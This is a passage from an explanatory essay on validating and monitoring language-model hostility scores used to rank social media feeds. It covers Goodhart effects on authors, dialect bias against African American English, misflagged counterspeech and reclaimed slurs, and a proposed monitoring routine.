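The third rule in the table catches Post C because of what the commentator proposes, not how he says it. His supporters will call this censorship of a political opinion, and the platform can't answer that it is only enforcing good manners. It has to defend the view that votes should count, and state that view in the published rule.

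## Checking the score after it has begun to steer a feed

Researchers usually validate a score on posts whose authors weren't writing with the score in mind. Once a platform ranks posts by the score, authors gain or lose likes because of it, posts reach different readers, and the mix of posts in the feed changes. Any of these changes can make the original validation out of date, even if the model and prompt stay the same. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

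The experiments on readers couldn't have revealed this, because they changed too few people's feeds for authors to notice.

### Authors learn what gets likes

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, tested whether people express more outrage after others reward them for it. They trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets to detect expressions of moral outrage, then applied it to 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users. About half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation. The rest were less political and had tweeted about the forcible removal of a passenger from an overbooked United Airlines plane.

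The researchers checked whether users expressed more outrage the day after their outraged tweets received more likes and shares. They controlled for how much each user tweeted, the user's earlier outrage, and feedback on the user's other tweets. A doubling of the feedback for outrage predicted 2 to 3% more outrage the next day. This effect was small, but it was weaker among users with a longer history of tweeting, who may already have mostly adapted.

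These data can't show that the likes caused the outrage, so the researchers also ran two experiments on a simulated Twitter, with 120 people in each. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from their "new network". Some participants saw nine tweets that expressed outrage, and the others saw none. Everyone then chose 30 times between an outraged tweet and a neutral one to repost, and saw how many likes each choice earned.

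On their first choice, before they had received any likes, people who had seen the outraged feed favoured outrage by odds of about 5 to 1, while those who had seen the neutral feed favoured the neutral tweet by about 1.7 to 1. In the first experiment, outraged tweets got more likes, and both groups chose them more often over time. In the second, neutral tweets got more likes in the group that had seen the neutral feed, and its members learned to choose those. People can therefore learn to choose neutral tweets as well as outraged ones. But participants could earn a bonus for collecting likes, and they picked tweets instead of writing them, so the experiments don't show how much people would change on their own accounts.

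A platform that moves posts down mostly reduces the likes they get, and the evidence that getting fewer likes changes what authors post is weaker than the evidence for getting more. In both groups of Twitter users, getting more likes than usual for outrage predicted more outrage, but the results for getting fewer than usual differed between the groups. Authors may therefore learn more slowly from a penalty than from a reward.

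Brady and colleagues measured what people expressed rather than what they felt, and they suggest that social media may separate the two. Their later study gives this idea little support, since how much authors had been rewarded for outrage in the past didn't predict how much observers overestimated their feelings. But even a modest separation would matter if the score is read as a measure of the author. Suppose that 200 of a platform's 1,000 authors dislike the other party, and that the score starts with the 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity used in earlier examples. The platform ranks flagged posts lower, and half of the hostile authors it had flagged then learn to word their posts calmly, without liking the other party any better.

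| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile authors flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Other authors flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 50% |
| Estimated share of hostile authors, corrected with the original error rates | 20% | 8.6% |
| Actual share of hostile authors | 20% | 20% |

A platform that trusted its estimate would announce that hostility had more than halved. The correction fails because it still uses a detection rate of 80% for hostile authors, when the score's actual rate has fallen to 40%.

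### The same post for a different audience

A post's average effect depends on who reads it, and a ranking system changes who reads it. In exploratory analyses, Jia and colleagues found that downranking reduced animosity among people weakly attached to their party (d = 0.29 in the first study). The reduction among strong partisans (d = 0.22) could have been due to chance. The third study, which used GPT-4's scores, showed the same pattern (0.26 and 0.14). The effects in the two groups are too close to establish that weak partisans react more, but they plausibly do.

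Suppose an insult cools a weak partisan's feelings by 0.04 degrees and a strong partisan's by 0.01. If both kinds of reader see it equally often, the average effect is 0.025 degrees. The platform then moves insults down the feed, so only people who look for them still see them, and nine in ten of those people are strong partisans. The average effect falls to 0.013 degrees. The text and its score have not changed, but a penalty based on the original average is now nearly twice as large as it should be.

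### Hostility without marked words

Authors can adapt most easily when a score depends on particular words, as it did under the original AAPA prompts, which gave points for name-calling. The commentator who wrote Post C, the calm proposal not to certify the other party's wins, doesn't have to adapt. If his allies see insults disappear from the feed while his post does well, they can copy his style and keep their aims.

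Moderation software already has trouble with hostility of this kind. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Amazon. All five missed too much implicit hate speech, which conveys contempt for a group without slurs or threats. One sentence in the test material presents a correlation between skin colour and people's worth as if it were a scientific finding. The services often relied on group names such as "black", so they also flagged harmless posts about the groups they were meant to protect.

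### Errors that follow a dialect

A score can be wrong more often about some authors than about others. The best-known case concerns African American English, a dialect with over 30 million speakers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts the early research. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that toxicity labels in widely used datasets correlated with markers of the dialect. Models trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. Some of the bias comes from human raters. In a 2022 study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

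Authors can be affected even if they never mention race. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites work in which dialect features alone drew extra flags for harmful content. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, scored text in African American English 1.8 times as high on average as text in Standard American English.

The evidence on language models is less direct. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. These were 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on African American texts than on paired texts in white mainstream English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models and found that they tended to continue a passage in Standard English even when it had begun in the dialect, especially after phrases like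 "ain't nobody". Neither study had a model score posts for hostility. A platform can test its own prompt by having speakers of the dialect write a few hundred posts in both varieties. If the two versions mean the same and one consistently scores higher, the dialect is affecting the score.

A higher error rate in one dialect would barely affect a score's overall accuracy. If 5% of harmless posts are in that dialect and the rest are in Standard English, a score that wrongly flags 20% of the dialect posts and 10% of the others wrongly flags 10.5% of harmless posts overall.

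### Quoting, condemning and reclaiming

People who argue against hostile speech often have to repeat it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested language models on such replies. GPT-4 labelled 8.9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful, and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. Among replies to hate speech, it wrongly flagged 29% of those with quotation marks and 7% of those without. For misinformation, the figures were 25% and 10%. The percentages suggest, however, that only seven of the replies to hate speech had quotation marks. A year later, Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial services also flagged too much speech against hate.

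Gligorić and colleagues removed most of these errors with a better prompt, which explained the difference between using hateful words and mentioning them, gave examples, and told GPT-4 to reason step by step. Its error rate on replies to hate speech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell only slightly, from 80% to 78%.

Prompts helped less with reclaimed slurs, which some members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, note that Perspective is now deprecated and that platforms are turning to language models. They tested four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, and four moderation systems on 300 posts, each labelled by at least five members of the relevant community. No system's decisions reliably matched the community's labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black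 communities. Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

Some of this disagreement may arise because the annotators had to suppose that the author belonged to the group, while the task that Chance and Chang describe for the models doesn't include that supposition. The difference may also explain why prompts helped more in one study than in the other. A post usually makes clear whether its author is quoting an insult, but often not whether she belongs to the group it targets, and no prompt can supply that information. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at recognising quotation.

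How serious these errors are depends on what the platform claims.

| Error | Author reading | Reader reading | Environment reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score for a dialect | Wrong: the author isn't hostile | Wrong, unless readers react badly to the dialect | Wrong: ordinary talk counts as hostile |
| High score for quoting or condemning | Wrong: the author rejects the view | Unknown: a quoted insult may still affect readers | Wrong: the post reports or opposes hostility |
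| High score for a reclaimed slur | Wrong if the author means it warmly | Depends on who reads it | Depends on how the community uses the word |
| Low score for calm hostility | Wrong if the author holds the view | Wrong if the post changes readers | Wrong if the claim covers proposals as well as insults |

The exception for dialect in the reader column is uncomfortable. If prejudiced readers do feel colder after reading African American English, a score that penalises the dialect predicts their reaction correctly, but the platform would then be hiding people's posts because of other people's prejudice. It should exclude dialect from the score even if that makes the predictions slightly worse.

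### Why complaints won't reveal the errors

A platform might expect its users to report mistakes. In their first study, Jia and colleagues asked participants how far the platform had threatened users' freedom of expression, manipulated or pressured them, or made decisions for them. People whose feed blurred high-scoring posts behind a content warning perceived more of a threat than people with any other feed, by 0.57 to 0.77 standard deviations. Downranking and removal didn't raise such concerns. The researchers attribute the concern about warnings to conservatives, but the evidence for a difference between the parties was only marginal (p = 0.06).

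All three feeds used the same scores, so people were probably reacting to how visible the penalty was. If a platform chooses the method that attracts the fewest objections, it will probably choose the one whose mistakes are hardest to notice. The participants were also readers, and an author who learned that her posts had lost most of their audience because of her dialect might see a much greater threat. Platforms should therefore tell authors when they move a post down and let them appeal, but they also need checks that don't depend on complaints.

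### A monitoring routine

A platform should first rule out a change in the rater. Jia and colleagues warn that platforms need to monitor a model's ratings closely, because its agreement with people may shift over time. A platform can keep a fixed set of posts and score them again every month. It should score each post several times, since a language model can give the same post different ratings on different runs. Because the posts stay the same, a shift in the averages means the rater has changed.

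After that, the platform needs to regularly check each reading it relies on. If a check gives a bad result but the score still puts posts in the right order, the platform can recalibrate it, for example by treating a 5 as a 4. If the score counts the wrong things, the platform has to rewrite the item (the question it puts to the model) and validate the new version. If neither works, it should withdraw the claim, though it may still have another use for the score.

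| Check | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of authors | Reports have risen or fallen by a similar amount at every score | Recalibrate |
| | Authors with the same feelings score differently because of dialect or quotation | Rewrite the item |
| | Scores hardly correlate with reports any more | Withdraw the claim about authors |
| Holdout of readers | Higher scores still mean larger effects, but the size has changed | Recalibrate |
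| | Calm posts with low scores cool readers as much as insults do | Rewrite the item |
| | Higher scores no longer mean larger effects | Withdraw the claim about readers |
| Survey of norms | Trained coders find new error rates in a fresh sample of posts | Recalibrate |
| | The hostile share falls, norms don't improve, and coders find more calm hostility | Rewrite the item |
| | The hostile share and perceived norms keep moving apart after a rewrite | Withdraw the claim about public talk |

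The platform asks a panel of a few hundred randomly chosen authors what they felt and what they meant to express. The panel should include enough authors with low-scoring posts to catch people who have learned to sound calm, and enough speakers of each large dialect to compare the groups. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, two rounds of 300 authors each give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about half a point. The platform should replace panel members regularly, because people who expect questions about their posts may write them differently.

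The holdout is a small random group of users for whom the platform ignores the score. The difference between their warmth toward the other party and everyone else's shows the score's current effect. Detecting an effect as small as the average in the six-month trial would take about 22,000 people in each group. To find out which posts are responsible, the platform also needs to hold back single posts at random, as described earlier.

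If the difference between the groups shrinks, the score may have stopped working, or it may have worked so well that authors have stopped writing insults. Coders can tell which by comparing posts from the holdout's feed with a sample from before the launch. If the insults have gone and nothing hostile has replaced them, the platform should keep the penalty.

The survey of norms can be less frequent, perhaps twice a year. An election or a riot can change the answers regardless of the feed, so the platform should compare them with answers from communities where it doesn't use the score. It should also set the thresholds for all three checks before the first results arrive, since a team whose feed depends on the score will be tempted to wait for one more survey.
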